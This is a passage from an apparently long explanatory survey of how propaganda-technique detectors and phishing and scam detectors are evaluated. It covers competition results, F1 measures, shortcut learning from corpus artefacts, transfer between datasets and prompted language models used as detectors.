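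When a detector looks for several techniques, there are also two ways to calculate F1. Micro F1 pools the labels for all techniques, so common techniques count for more. Macro F1 calculates a separate F1 for each technique and averages them, so a technique with 20 examples counts as much as one with 2,000. On Italian news in 2023, for example, the detector built by Hromádka and colleagues had a micro F1 of 0.55 but a macro F1 of 0.21, so it did reasonably well on common techniques and badly on many rare ones.

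### Why longer units get higher scores

Suppose one sentence in five contains a persuasion technique and these sentences are scattered at random. A useless detector that flags every unit of text has a recall of 1, and its precision is the share *p* of units that contain a technique. Its F1 is therefore 2*p*/(1 + *p*), which rises quickly with the length of the unit because longer units are more likely to contain a technique.

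| Unit | Share that contains a technique | F1 if the detector flags everything |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Paragraph of 5 sentences | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Article of 30 sentences | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 |

In the 2025 Slavic competition, teams had to decide whether a paragraph contained any persuasion technique. The best F1 scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.96, depending on the language, and Piskorski and colleagues describe the task as relatively simple. But 444 of the 590 Russian paragraphs contained a technique, so a detector that flagged every paragraph would have scored 0.86, and the best team scored 0.87. In Slovene, 157 of the 487 paragraphs contained a technique, so flagging every paragraph would have scored 0.49, and the best team scored 0.86. Only the Slovene result is therefore evidence of much skill, even though the two winning scores are almost identical.

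Labeling longer units of text also hides mistakes. If a detector wrongly flags a harmless phrase in a paragraph that contains loaded language elsewhere, its "yes" for the paragraph counts as correct. If it has to mark the exact passage, the same mistake counts as both a false positive and a miss. A detector can also notice the right technique but get the passage's boundaries wrong.

In the Hack the News datathon of January 2019, deciding whether a text was propaganda was far easier than finding and naming the techniques in it. The best F1 for finding and naming techniques was 0.10. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Domain Learning for Classifying Propaganda in Online Contents*, put the leaderboard scores for classifying texts at around 0.90. They warn that such scores make propaganda detection look like a solved problem, when most of the positive examples were simple cases of loaded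 language.

### Competition results from 2020 to 2025

The table below gives the best official scores from five competitions. The competitions used different units, techniques and measures, so the scores don't show whether detectors improved from year to year.

| Competition | Task | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2020, English news | Find passages | F1 0.52 |
| SemEval-2020, English news | Name the technique in a given passage (14 techniques) | Micro F1 0.64 |
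| SemEval-2023, news in nine languages | Label paragraphs (23 techniques) | Average micro F1 0.45 for six languages in the training data, 0.37 for three others |
| CheckThat! 2024, news in five languages | Find and name passages (23 techniques) | Micro F1 0.09 (English) to 0.30 (Arabic) |
| Slavic task 2025, five languages | Decide whether a paragraph contains any technique | F1 0.86 to 0.96 |
| Slavic task 2025, five languages | Label paragraphs (25 techniques) | Micro F1 0.30 to 0.49 |
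| Ukrainian task 2025, Telegram posts | Label posts (10 techniques) | Macro F1 0.49 |
| Ukrainian task 2025, Telegram posts | Find passages | F1 0.64 |

Hromádka and colleagues built the 2023 winner by fine-tuning XLM-RoBERTa, a transformer pre-trained on text in about 100 languages, on the training data for all six languages together. Their detector came first in six of the nine test languages, including two of the three that were missing from the training data. Such a detector can work in a language missing from its fine-tuning data because pre-training gives similar vectors to words with similar meanings in different languages.

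On average, the detector's micro F1 was 0.08 lower on languages it had not been trained to label, but the individual scores don't all follow that pattern. It scored 0.46 on Georgian, which it had not been trained to label, and 0.36 on English, which had the most training articles. The Georgian score is imprecise because the test set had only 29 articles. The English score may have more to do with how the articles were labeled. Piskorski and colleagues took the English training articles from the 2019 corpus and adapted the old labels, which came to about 16 per article, compared with about 33 in the new English test articles. A detector that had learned how much to flag from the older labels would have missed many of the newer ones.

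Scores fell sharply in 2024, when CheckThat!, a series of competitions on fact-checking and media analysis, asked teams to find passages and name the technique in each in one step. Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Persuasion Techniques*, used a fairly lenient scoring rule. A prediction with the right label got full credit if it covered at least half of the annotators' passage and was no more than twice as long. Even so, the best micro F1 was 0.09 in English and between 0.11 and 0.12 in Bulgarian, Portuguese and Slovene. Only two teams submitted results, so these scores are a poor guide to the best that was possible.

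The organizers' own detector would have ranked roughly first to third in each of the six training languages on the 2023 paragraphs, but it scored only 0.08 in English on the 2024 passages. The change from paragraphs to passages probably explains much of this drop. Poor labels may also contribute, since the English annotators had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.17 before consolidation. But poor labels can't be the whole explanation, because the Portuguese annotators reached 0.59 and the detector still scored only 0.13 on their articles.

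Arabic was the exception, with a micro F1 of 0.30 for the winning team. Loaded language made up 61% of the Arabic labels, so a detector could get a good micro F1 by recognizing that one technique. The winner's macro F1, which gives every technique equal weight, was 0.08.

In 2025 the Slavic competition returned to paragraphs. Some scores were slightly higher than in 2023, but Piskorski and colleagues consider the results largely similar and too low to be usable, even for the easier techniques. The Ukrainian competition used shorter texts and fewer techniques. Its organizers collected more than 9,500 Telegram posts in Ukrainian and Russian, and annotators marked manipulation in 68% of them. Akhynko and colleagues came second at labelling posts and third at finding passages.

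### Which techniques detectors recognize

Two very different detectors had trouble with mostly the same techniques. The first column below gives F1 scores for ApplicaAI's 2020 detector, which had to name techniques in passages from English news. The second gives F1 scores for the detector by Akhynko and colleagues, which had to label whole Telegram posts.

| Technique | English news, 2020 | Telegram posts, 2025 |
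|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Name calling | 0.76 | – |
| Flag-waving | 0.70 | – |
| Glittering generalities | – | 0.64 |
| Appeal to fear | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Thought-terminating cliché | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Whataboutism | 0.28 (with straw man and red herring) | 0.30 |
| Straw man | – | 0.29 |
| Causal oversimplification | 0.23 | – |
| Bandwagon | 0.08 (with *reductio ad Hitlerum*) | 0.22 |

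Detectors do worse on rare techniques partly because they have few examples to learn from. The Telegram test set had 2,959 posts with loaded language and only 207 with a straw man. But frequency isn't the only factor, because the detector's F1 for clichés was about half its F1 for glittering generalities, even though the two were almost equally common (695 and 723 posts).

Some techniques are easier to detect because they are visible in the choice of words. "Heartless", for example, is loaded in almost any sentence about a council. To recognize a straw man, a reader has to compare what someone said with what the writer claims they said, and the original statement may be several paragraphs away or in another article. Trained annotators also find techniques like this among the hardest to identify, so detectors have a harder task and less reliable labels to learn from.

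Developers can sometimes improve detection of a specific technique by adding a feature built for it. A detector that processes one passage and a few words around it can't tell whether the article repeats the phrase later, so several teams in 2020 added a separate check for repetition. One team's check searched the surrounding text for a similar sequence of words and labelled the passage as repetition if the match was close enough. Piskorski and colleagues suggest that simple rules could also help find oversimplification, because many examples follow clear grammatical patterns, but a straw man has no such pattern for a rule to match.

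### Prompting a language model instead

Developers can use an LLM judge instead of training a detector. In *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?*, Jose and Greenstadt (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on six techniques from the 2019 corpus. They used several kinds of prompt, including some with a worked example and some that asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 did best, with a macro F1 of 0.16, but they report a score of 0.67 for ApplicaAI's fine-tuned transformer.

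The two scores come from different tasks, so the gap between them is less decisive than it looks. The language models had to find the passages in a full article. ApplicaAI's scores for the six techniques exactly match its scores on the 2020 development data, where it was given the correct passages and only had to name the technique. A fairer comparison is with an older transformer-based detector that had to both find and name the passages. Its macro F1 was 0.14, slightly below GPT-4's. The study is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuned detectors were better than prompted models, though it does show that the prompted models of 2024 reproduced the annotators' labels poorly.

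GPT-4's main problem was that it flagged too many passages. With a simple prompt, it found 46% of the passages that annotators had labelled as doubt, but fewer than 5% of its flags for doubt matched a label. Jose and Greenstadt suggest that some of the extra flags may have been real instances the annotators had missed. This is plausible, given how many passages individual annotators overlooked, but someone would have to read the flagged passages to find out.

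Jose and Greenstadt also entered the 2025 Slavic competition, using the newer models GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini without any training. They divided the 25 techniques into two groups and ran a separate prompt for each to keep the prompts manageable. Their system had the highest macro F1 in four of the five languages, scoring 0.21 to 0.32. But it ranked last in four languages and second to last in the fifth at deciding whether a paragraph contained any technique.

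These results make sense if the two approaches learn different things. A prompted model gets as long a definition for a rare technique, such as false equivalence, as for a common one, such as loaded language. This reduces its disadvantage with rare techniques, which count as much as common ones in macro F1. A fine-tuned detector learns from thousands of examples how readily annotators apply a label, which helps it distinguish paragraphs that contain a technique from those that don't. Prompted detectors are also sensitive to the wording of the definitions. Another team in the same competition got considerably better results after having a language model rewrite them. GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini were small models even in 2025, so much stronger models may well do better with the same prompts.

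### Do detectors learn propaganda or its source?

A detector can score well on test articles for reasons that have little to do with propaganda. The clearest example comes from corpora in which every article has the label of the outlet that published it. Da San Martino and colleagues describe two of these in their 2020 survey. TSHP-17 has 22,580 articles from 11 sources, each labelled as trusted news, satire, hoax or propaganda. QProp has 51,294 articles from 104 outlets, labelled as propaganda or not.

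Labelling articles by outlet saves a lot of work, but it gives the detector a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label for reasons unrelated to its meaning. All the propaganda in TSHP-17 comes from two outlets. A detector can classify those articles correctly by recognizing an outlet's usual subjects, regular writers' names, or quotation format. It would then also flag the outlet's harmless articles, such as weather reports, and miss propaganda from outlets it had never encountered.

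The evidence suggests that some propaganda detectors learn to recognize an article's source instead of propaganda. A classifier trained on word and phrase counts from the TSHP-17 dataset worked well only on articles from sources in its training data. The QProp dataset includes more outlets to reduce the problem. After experiments with many kinds of features, the QProp paper still concluded that outlet labels can encourage a detector to predict the source. It recommended testing on outlets that are absent from the training data, which reveals the shortcut but doesn't remove it.

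Labels on passages are better in this respect, because the annotators had to point to particular words. But the 2020 competition didn't test detectors on new outlets either, since the test articles came from the same sources as the training articles. Even so, some teams did much worse on the test articles than on the development articles they had used to compare their systems. The team with the best development score for finding passages, 0.53, scored 0.37 on the test articles and came 25th, probably because it had adjusted its detector too closely to the 75 development articles.

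Akhynko and colleagues built a baseline without a fine-tuned language model. It used simple features, such as the number of words and question marks, and measured how closely a post resembled labeled training posts. Its macro F1 was 0.41, compared with 0.45 for their complete system, so resemblance to training posts seems to account for much of the complete system's performance. The organizers also apparently split the posts without regard to date, so a test post could be about the same event as a training post. The score may be lower for posts about new events.

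The same detector reached an F1 of 0.47 for cherry-picking, the selective use of facts. This is surprising because cherry-picking, like card-stacking, depends on what the writer left out. The detector may have learned what cherry-picked posts tend to look like, for instance that they quote isolated figures. That would be useful for finding possible cases on Telegram, but an honest post with a single statistic might get the same label.

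One team in the Slavic competition tried to keep its detector from relying on subject matter. It had GPT-4 rewrite training texts in a neutral style with the same meaning, then trained the detector to separate each original from its neutral version. In principle, this forces the detector to use the persuasive wording, since both texts have the same topic. The organizers think this probably explains the team's good results, but it never beat their plain baseline by more than 0.02 in F1, so any benefit was small.

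### Moving a detector to another kind of text

Wang and colleagues tested how well detectors transfer between news, political speeches and tweets. They assembled five collections: whole speeches, single sentences from speeches, whole news articles, single sentences from news articles, and tweets. They trained detectors on one collection and tested them on the same collection or a different one.

When the training and test texts came from the same collection, the best detectors had F1 scores above 0.80 on four of the five collections and about 0.65 on the fifth, which contained news sentences. Removing proper nouns such as "Iran" lowered the scores of detectors based on word counts, so Wang and colleagues conclude that these detectors had partly learned topics. The scores of detectors that used broader categories, such as first-person pronouns or words for negative emotions, hardly changed.

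Detectors could use other shortcuts to predict the labels in these collections. The researchers assumed that Joseph Goebbels's speeches were more propagandistic than Winston Churchill's, and Donald Trump's more than Barack Obama's, though they acknowledge that all four gave some propagandistic speeches. A detector could do well on the speeches simply by recognizing the speaker. The propaganda tweets came from Russia's Internet Research Agency in 2016, while the ordinary tweets were a random sample from June 2009, so a detector could separate many of them by the news events they mentioned. A high score within one of these collections is therefore weak evidence that a detector recognizes propaganda.

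To make their detector less dependent on such details, Wang and colleagues trained it on pairs of texts. The detector scored each text from 0 to 1, and training adjusted its weights only when the more propagandistic text in a pair scored less than 0.2 above the other. Training an ordinary classifier keeps pushing one text's score towards 1 and the other's towards 0, which rewards the classifier for using every small difference between the collections.

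All the detectors did much worse on texts from a different collection. The one trained on pairs generally transferred better than the others, although an ordinary neural network did slightly better on some collections when it was trained and tested on the same collection. Transfer was best from whole news articles to sentences from other news articles, where the length of the text changed but the genre didn't. These detectors were simpler than today's transformers, which learn far more about language before they are trained to detect propaganda. But newer detectors still have difficulty when the genre changes. In the 2025 Slavic competition, the scores for naming techniques were lowest in Russian, the only language in which the texts weren't parliamentary debates.

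## How do phishing and scam detectors work?

A phishing detector usually labels a whole message as phishing or legitimate, whereas propaganda detectors look for named techniques. Researchers often report accuracies above 98%, which is hard to reconcile with the amount of phishing that still reaches inboxes. Much of the discrepancy comes from the email collections they use to train and test their detectors.

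### What a detector can check besides the words

A mail provider can check more than an email's wording. The message about the suspended gas account, for example, has a header, a technical record that accompanies every email and lists the servers that handled it. Companies can publish a list of the servers that may send mail in their name, so the provider can check whether the message came from a server on the gas company's list. The provider can also compare the link with blocklists of known phishing sites, or check whether it leads to the company's real website. These checks have gaps. Das, Baki and colleagues (2019) point out in *SOK*, a survey of phishing research, that people maintain blocklists by hand, so a site that exists only briefly may vanish before anyone lists it.

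*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2025) measured how much the sender, links and attachment names help language models classify email. Two models sorted 23,100 emails into phishing, spam and valid mail, once from the subject and body alone and once with these details added. With the details, Qwen-2.5-72B called 882 phishing emails valid, down from 1,190, and Gemini 3.1 Pro called 215 valid emails phishing, down from 398. The benefit may be smaller on real mail, because a language model invented many of the links. Its instructions required deceptive domains in the phishing emails it wrote but allowed official domains in the legitimate ones.

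None of this evidence exists for a language model's continuation, so only methods that work from the wording can be applied to it. A base model may well write a sender's address and a link, but these are generated text too. There is no sending server to check, and looking up the link would not show where the message came from.

### Weighted word counts

The simplest text detectors combine word counts with logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score for every word and turns the total into a probability. Most of them adjust the counts with TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), so that words found in nearly every email count for little. If *n* of the *N* emails in a collection contain a word, the word's value in a message is, in the basic version:

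$$x = (\text{number of times the word occurs in the message}) \times \ln\frac{N}{n}$$

The detector multiplies each word's value by its learned weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies the sigmoid function to the sum. Here is an invented example with a collection of 1,000 emails.

| Word | Emails that contain it | ln(*N*/*n*) | Learned weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1,000 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
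| account | 200 | 1.61 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| verify | 50 | 3.00 | 0.8 | 2.40 |
| Houston | 100 | 2.30 | −1.5 | −3.45 |

If the constant is −1, the message "Verify the account" scores −1 + 2.40 + 0.80 = 2.20, which the sigmoid function converts to a phishing probability of 0.90. Adding "Houston" before "account" lowers the score to −1.25 and the probability to 0.22. The word's large negative weight would make sense if most of the legitimate emails in the collection came from a company in Houston. But it would be useless to people whose colleagues work elsewhere, and it would help a scammer who happened to mention Houston get past the detector.

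Word counts also leave out word order. A bank's warning that "we will never ask you to verify your account" contains the same suspicious words as a message asking you to verify it.

### Transformers, persuasion features and prompts

A fine-tuned transformer can use word order. Researchers often use small models such as DistilBERT with a classification head, as in propaganda detection. Larger models can also produce the label as text. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral with 8 to 12 billion parameters to answer "SPAM" or "LEGIT", and measured confidence by the probability of the first generated token.

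Some researchers add features for Cialdini's persuasion principles, such as authority and scarcity. *AURA* (2026) cites a study in which such features raised F-scores by 5–20% over detectors that used only the content of the emails. But *Cognitive Triaging of Phishing Attacks* (2019) notes that any attempt to influence behavior, including advertisements and an organization's own policies, will use some variation of these principles. *SoK* (2025) warns that such features don't directly indicate phishing intent. The features help a detector to the extent that persuasion is less common in the legitimate mail in its training data. If that mail consists mostly of notes between colleagues, the detector may learn to treat all persuasion as suspicious.

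How often a persuasion principle appears in phishing is a poor guide to how well it works. *Lumen* (2021), which presents a classifier for influence cues, reviews two studies. In one, a researcher labelled about 200 phishing emails by hand and found that authority was the most common principle. In the other, an experiment with more than 2,000 people, emails that used authority got the lowest response rate and those that used liking got the highest.

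Prompted language models need no labelled emails, but their results vary widely. Bobe and colleagues tested three models before fine-tuning them and got F1 scores between 0.44 and 0.48 on emails from the Enron corpus, which combines mail from the energy company Enron with spam added by researchers. *E-PhishGen* (Pajola, Caripoti and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 0.90 to 0.94 for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on versions of the same corpus. The two studies used different models and prompts. Bobe and colleagues also counted any answer that didn't begin with one of the two permitted words as wrong, so their low scores may partly reflect models failing to follow the format.

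Confidence scores from prompted models call for similar caution. *JEV vs. LLMs* (2026) compares prompted models on 1,500 emails. It takes each model's confidence from the text of its answer and uses 0.5 if it finds none. The models received a fixed set of metadata fields rather than the full message bodies, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well they recognize phishing from its wording.

### How researchers assemble email corpora

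Real workplace email is private, and companies are reluctant to share the attacks they receive, so researchers rely on a few old public collections. Many of these contain only one kind of mail. The Nazario corpus, for example, has only phishing, so researchers who use it to train a detector have to add legitimate mail from somewhere else, typically the Enron corpus or the SpamAssassin corpus, which a spam-filter project released in the early 2000s.

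In *Why Phishing Emails Escape Detection*, Champa, Rabbi and Zibran (2024) combined 1,565 phishing emails that Nazario had collected between 2015 and 2022 with 1,500 legitimate ones from SpamAssassin and four other corpora, the newest of which dates from 2008. One of their five detectors scored 100% on every measure, and the worst scored 97%. Champa and colleagues take these results as a sign of the quality of their data. But every phishing email was at least seven years newer than every legitimate one, and the detectors' input included the date, so a rule that flagged everything sent after 2008 would also have scored 100%. Even without the date, a detector might recognize newer emails because they mention products and services that didn't exist when the older ones were written.

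Many corpora also treat spam as phishing. Pajola and colleagues reviewed 100 papers and found that most used the same eight datasets, nearly all of them from before 2010 and all in English. One of their examples, a SpamAssassin email offering a vacation package and a "Pentium PC Giveaway", is a dubious advertisement but not necessarily an attempt to steal anything. Current language models seem to distinguish spam from phishing. In the study by Toth and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro misclassified 4,930 spam emails as valid and only 434 as phishing. A detector trained on spam labelled as phishing may therefore mostly detect pushy advertising.

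Individual labels can also be wrong. Toth and colleagues found that one "phishing" email in the Nazario corpus was a genuine inquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Bobe and colleagues found an email labelled as legitimate in SpamAssassin that was a classic advance-fee scam, opening with a request for the reader's confidence in a transaction. They then used their best model to search for more errors, and its confident predictions contradicted 17% of the labels in the Enron corpus. That figure is at best an upper estimate of the error rate, because nobody checked most of the disputed emails and the model also makes mistakes.

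Phishing makes up about half of many corpora but a tiny share of real mail. Das and colleagues calculate that if 10% of emails are attacks and a detector is 90% accurate, only half of the emails it flags are attacks. If a large company handles a million emails a day, of which 100 are phishing, the same detector would catch 90 of them but also flag 99,990 legitimate emails.

### Detectors that recognize the corpus

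*Context-Aware Phishing Email Detection Using Machine Learning and NLP* (2026) reports that "enron", "vince" and "houston" were among the strongest signs of legitimate mail for its detector. These words identify correspondence from Enron, which had its headquarters in Houston, rather than legitimate email in general.

In *The Fragility of Phishing Detection Models*, Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan (2026) trained two linear classifiers on weighted word counts to identify which of six corpora an email came from. The corpora included Enron, SpamAssassin and Nazario, and the classifiers were right 97.2% and 98.1% of the time. Two of the corpora, Nazario and a collection of "Nigerian prince" scams, contain only phishing or fraud, so a detector that recognizes either one can label its emails correctly from the source alone.

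Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan also examined which words mattered most to their phishing detectors and what happened when they masked those words. They conclude that the detectors relied partly on corpus markers, dates, domain names and bits of headers. The classifiers' ability to name the source is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the detectors could have used this shortcut.

Testing on a merged corpus doesn't show how well a detector handles emails from new sources if the training and test emails come from the same sources. In *MeAJOR Corpus*, Mendes and Maia (2025) combined several collections into one of 135,894 emails, and their best detector reached an F1 of 0.983 when trained and tested on that collection. A more informative test is to train on all the corpora except one and test on the one left out. When Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan did this, their logistic regression detector had F1 scores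 between 0.82 and 0.90, and their other linear detector scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Detectors trained on one corpus gave much less stable results on the others. Variety in the training data therefore helps, and the detectors evidently learned something about phishing or spam that holds across collections, although an F1 of 0.85 is much worse than 0.99.

A simple way to look for shortcuts is to train a detector on information that shouldn't be enough to solve the task. If the detector still scores well, the benchmark needs scrutiny before anyone credits a model for doing well on it. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) applies this test to a well-known corpus of fake news, using only the articles' metadata. The same test would be easy to run on the Nazario emails, using only their dates.

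### What happens on unfamiliar mail

Pajola and colleagues ran the largest of these transfer tests. They trained six kinds of detector on each of eight datasets and tested every trained detector on all eight, repeating this five times with different random splits. The table below shows F1 scores for detectors trained on CEAS and TREC, two large corpora made for testing spam filters.

| Detector | Trained on | Score on the same dataset | Lowest score on another dataset | Average fall |
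|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes (word counts) | CEAS | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression (word counts) | CEAS | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| DistilBERT | CEAS | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Logistic regression (word counts) | TREC | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| DistilBERT | TREC | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.14 |

DistilBERT usually transferred better than word counts, and TREC, which has over 120,000 emails, was a better training set than CEAS. If anything, the averages overstate how well detectors transfer, because the eight datasets include two versions each of the Enron and Ling-Spam corpora, and detectors trained on one version did nearly as well on the other.

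Some F1 scores that look moderate are no better than a detector would get by flagging every email. Flagging everything would score 0.72 on CEAS, 0.64 on the larger Enron dataset and 0.45 on SpamAssassin. After training on Chataut, a newer dataset in which 80% of the emails are phishing, DistilBERT scored 0.71, 0.64 and 0.45 on these datasets. It had apparently learned to flag nearly all unfamiliar mail.

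Pajola and colleagues then created a new dataset of 16,616 emails in English, Italian and German. They had GPT-4o-mini invent companies in four countries, then employees with job titles, current projects and hobbies, and finally five legitimate and five phishing emails for each employee. Thirty people with some background in cybersecurity rated a sample of phishing emails from this and other datasets on a 1-to-5 scale for how convincing they were. The new emails averaged 3.4, compared with 2.7 for Nazario's and about 1.5 for those from Enron and SpamAssassin.

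On the English emails, detectors each trained on a single old dataset had F1 scores from 0 to 0.73, and training on all eight datasets raised the best score only to about 0.75. Flagging every email would have scored 0.69, so for practical purposes none of the trained detectors worked.

This does not mean that phishing by language models is especially hard to detect, because the new dataset differs from the old ones in many ways besides being written by a language model. Its emails are set in offices and are about 20 years newer, and its phishing emails are actual phishing rather than spam. Since GPT-4o-mini wrote the legitimate emails too, a detector couldn't have succeeded just by recognizing machine-generated text.

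Prompted language models did far better. Twelve of the 14 that Pajola and colleagues tested reached at least 0.8, and Claude 3.5 Haiku reached about 0.95. Prompting avoids the shortcuts that detectors learn from old training corpora, but the dataset may also be easy for a model that understands the text. In one pair of examples, an employee gets a legitimate email about scheduling a video call and a phishing email that urges him to verify his login details. If most pairs are like this, a model could do well by flagging any request for login details, even if it couldn't tell a fake request from a real one.

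*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) uses another synthetic benchmark that has this weakness by design. Researchers generated its 1,000 legitimate emails under rules that banned urgent language, verification requests and requests for credentials. In 98.4% of these emails, the links led to the sender's own domain. A prompted model that only compared the link's domain with the sender's raised few false alarms on the benchmark, but many more on legitimate emails that linked to other companies' sites.

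### Does corporate style look legitimate?

Researchers can also try to find out why a detector gave a particular answer. Bobe and colleagues used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction by comparing predictions with and without it. The effect of a word can depend on which other words are present, so SHAP averages over the possible combinations. Suppose a newsletter contains only two phrases that matter, and a detector gives these (invented) probabilities of spam:

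| Phrases present | Probability of spam |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 |
| "FREE" | 0.9 |
| "Industry News" | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.2 |

Adding "FREE" raises the probability by 0.4 if the other phrase is absent and by 0.1 if it is present, so its average contribution is 0.25. Adding "Industry News" lowers the probability by 0.4 without "FREE" and by 0.7 with it, so its average contribution is −0.55. The two contributions add up to −0.3, which is the whole change from 0.5 to 0.2. A long email has far too many combinations to try, so Bobe and colleagues used an approximation that groups neighbouring words.

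Bobe and colleagues applied the method to a version of Gemma that was trained on three corpora and had an F1 of 0.91 on a mixed test set. The model classified a computer-security newsletter labeled as spam as legitimate because phrases such as "Security" and "Industry News" outweighed "FREE" and "SPONSOR". After looking at several such cases, they concluded that the model had learned to equate the formal style of Enron's corporate email with legitimacy.

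Champa and colleagues had noticed a similar pattern when they read the emails their own detectors misclassified. Many of the phishing emails that escaped detection had few language errors and included technical terms, copyright notices or assurances about privacy. If a professional style makes a detector less likely to flag an email, that is a serious weakness, because language models can easily produce that style.

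The evidence is still thin. Bobe and colleagues chose their examples by hand and call the analysis a snapshot of one training setup. An industry newsletter isn't phishing, so the model's answer was arguably right and the label unhelpful. The fine-tuning also seems to have gone badly for some models. The three models trained only on Enron scored between 0.60 and 0.81 on other Enron emails, where Pajola and colleagues' logistic regression detector scored about 0.95. A more convincing test would be to take phishing emails that the model catches, rewrite them in corporate style with the same request, and measure how much the probability of spam falls.

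### When legitimate mail looks like phishing

A dataset removes some of these shortcuts if its phishing and legitimate messages share topics and style. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT to write pairs of emails for a fictitious company, then edited them by hand. A pair might be a legitimate and a phishing email about the same payroll adjustment, with a similar tone. The final set has 77 legitimate and 69 phishing emails, and the researchers recorded whether each contained any of six cues.

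| Cue | Legitimate emails | Phishing emails |
|---|---|---|
| Link | 52% | 67% |
| Attachment | 25% | 28% |
| Generic greeting | 45% | 61% |
| Urgent language | 10% | 62% |
| External sender | 18% | 74% |
| Request for personal information | 6% | 32% |

Thirty people judged every email, correctly identifying about 89% of the legitimate emails and 75% of the phishing ones. Each additional cue in a phishing email made people more likely to recognize it, but each additional cue in a legitimate email reduced the odds of a correct answer by about 32%. If 89% of people would otherwise judge a legitimate email correctly, one additional cue would lower that to about 84%, and three would lower it to about 72%.

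We would expect this from people who partly count cues, but the experiment may have encouraged them to do so. Participants first completed a training module that presented generic greetings, urgent language and requests for personal information as signs of phishing. Without it, the effect might have been smaller. The result is still relevant to automated detectors, because developers also train them to associate such cues with phishing.

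Winokur and colleagues also tested a logistic regression detector that had only the six cues. It reached an F1 of 0.74, so the cues are informative but far from sufficient. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.96 using the sender, subject and body. It was more accurate than the human participants even though it was trained on only about 130 emails. This may be because it picked up regularities in how ChatGPT and the editors wrote the two classes, a risk with synthetic emails that Winokur and colleagues acknowledge. The pairs could also have helped it if one email from a pair was in the training data and the other was in the test data. Matched topics make some shortcuts harder, but they can't rule out shortcuts based on how the emails were written.

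### Scams that unfold over many messages

In a romance or investment scam, the fraudster may chat with the victim for weeks before asking for money. A detector that processes these messages one at a time would classify most of them as harmless. For example, a suggestion to move to another app may not indicate a scam on its own, but it may be strong evidence of one if a stranger has already declared their love.

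*PreScam* (Sun, Ma et al., 2026) is a dataset for testing whether models can follow this progression. It started from 177,989 reports submitted to the Better Business Bureau's Scam Tracker in the US. GPT-4o-mini selected the reports that described a multi-turn conversation. Another language model then divided each conversation into initial contact, engagement and termination, the stage at which the scammer tries to get money or information. It also labelled the scammer's actions with psychological techniques. A threat to suspend someone's bank account within 24 hours, for example, was labelled "urgency and scarcity", "fear and intimidation" and "pretext and trust". After cleaning, 11,573 conversations in 20 categories remained.

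The benchmark has two tasks. In the first, a model reads the conversation so far and estimates the probability that the next turn will begin the termination stage. Sun and colleagues measure, among other things, how early the model warns of this when its false-positive rate is fixed at 10%. If the scammer asks for money at turn 8 and the model's risk score first crosses the threshold at turn 5, the warning counts as three turns early. In the second task, the model predicts what the scammer will do next.

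Transformers fine-tuned on the dataset predicted the termination stage much better than prompted language models did. Even strong language models predicted the scammer's next action with only moderate success. Sun and colleagues conclude that current models recognize some signs of a scam but struggle to track how the manipulation develops. I think this is plausible, but the fine-tuned models also had an advantage unrelated to understanding scams, because they could learn how long conversations in the dataset usually last before the scammer asks for something. The prompted models had no way of knowing this.

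The dataset's construction also limits what can be concluded about manipulation from the results. All the conversations come from scam reports, so a "false positive" is an alarm raised too early in a scam, not one raised about an innocent conversation. The researchers discarded any scammer action to which the model had assigned no psychological technique, such as simply sending a link. Every remaining action therefore counts as manipulative, and the dataset can't show how much of a real scam is ordinary conversation. The conversations are also reconstructed from victims' accounts, and victims are likely to remember the pressure better than the small talk.

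ConScamBench-278, a benchmark from *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026), tests only whether a conversation is a scam. It covers eight types of scam, drawn mostly from real fraud and partly from simulations written with the help of language models. The paper's detector has seven prompted components. One summarizes the conversation after the first three messages and assigns a threat level. It then updates the summary every five messages if it has found no threat, and every two if the threat is high. Another component uses the summary, the latest messages and the results of earlier checks to decide whether the conversation is leading to a scam. The summary saves the detector from reprocessing the whole conversation each time.

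The system correctly classified 97.8% of the 278 conversations in ConScamBench-278, making six errors. It also identified all 83 scams in a separate collection of romance fraud, but a detector that flagged every conversation would have done that too. If a sender claims to represent a known brand, the system's verification component searches the web for the company's official site and compares the contact details. Adnan and colleagues added this step because an earlier version missed common phishing texts with professional wording and genuine links but a fraudulent phone number.

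The high score on ConScamBench-278 is compatible with the poor scores on PreScam. Recognizing a scam after the scammer has asked for secrecy and money is much easier than predicting that request while the two people are still getting acquainted. At that stage, the scammer's messages may be identical to those of someone who really is looking for a friend.

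## What do propaganda detectors find in language-model text?

A propaganda detector trained on human-written news may flag a language model's article because it is propaganda or because of some other feature of the text. Detectors easily recognize propaganda that a model writes on request, because such text is full of strong language. Their results on a model's ordinary articles are harder to interpret. In the related field of fake-news detection, some detectors flag truthful articles largely because a machine wrote them.

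### Asking three models for propaganda

Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, trained two detectors on human-written news and applied them to articles by three language models.

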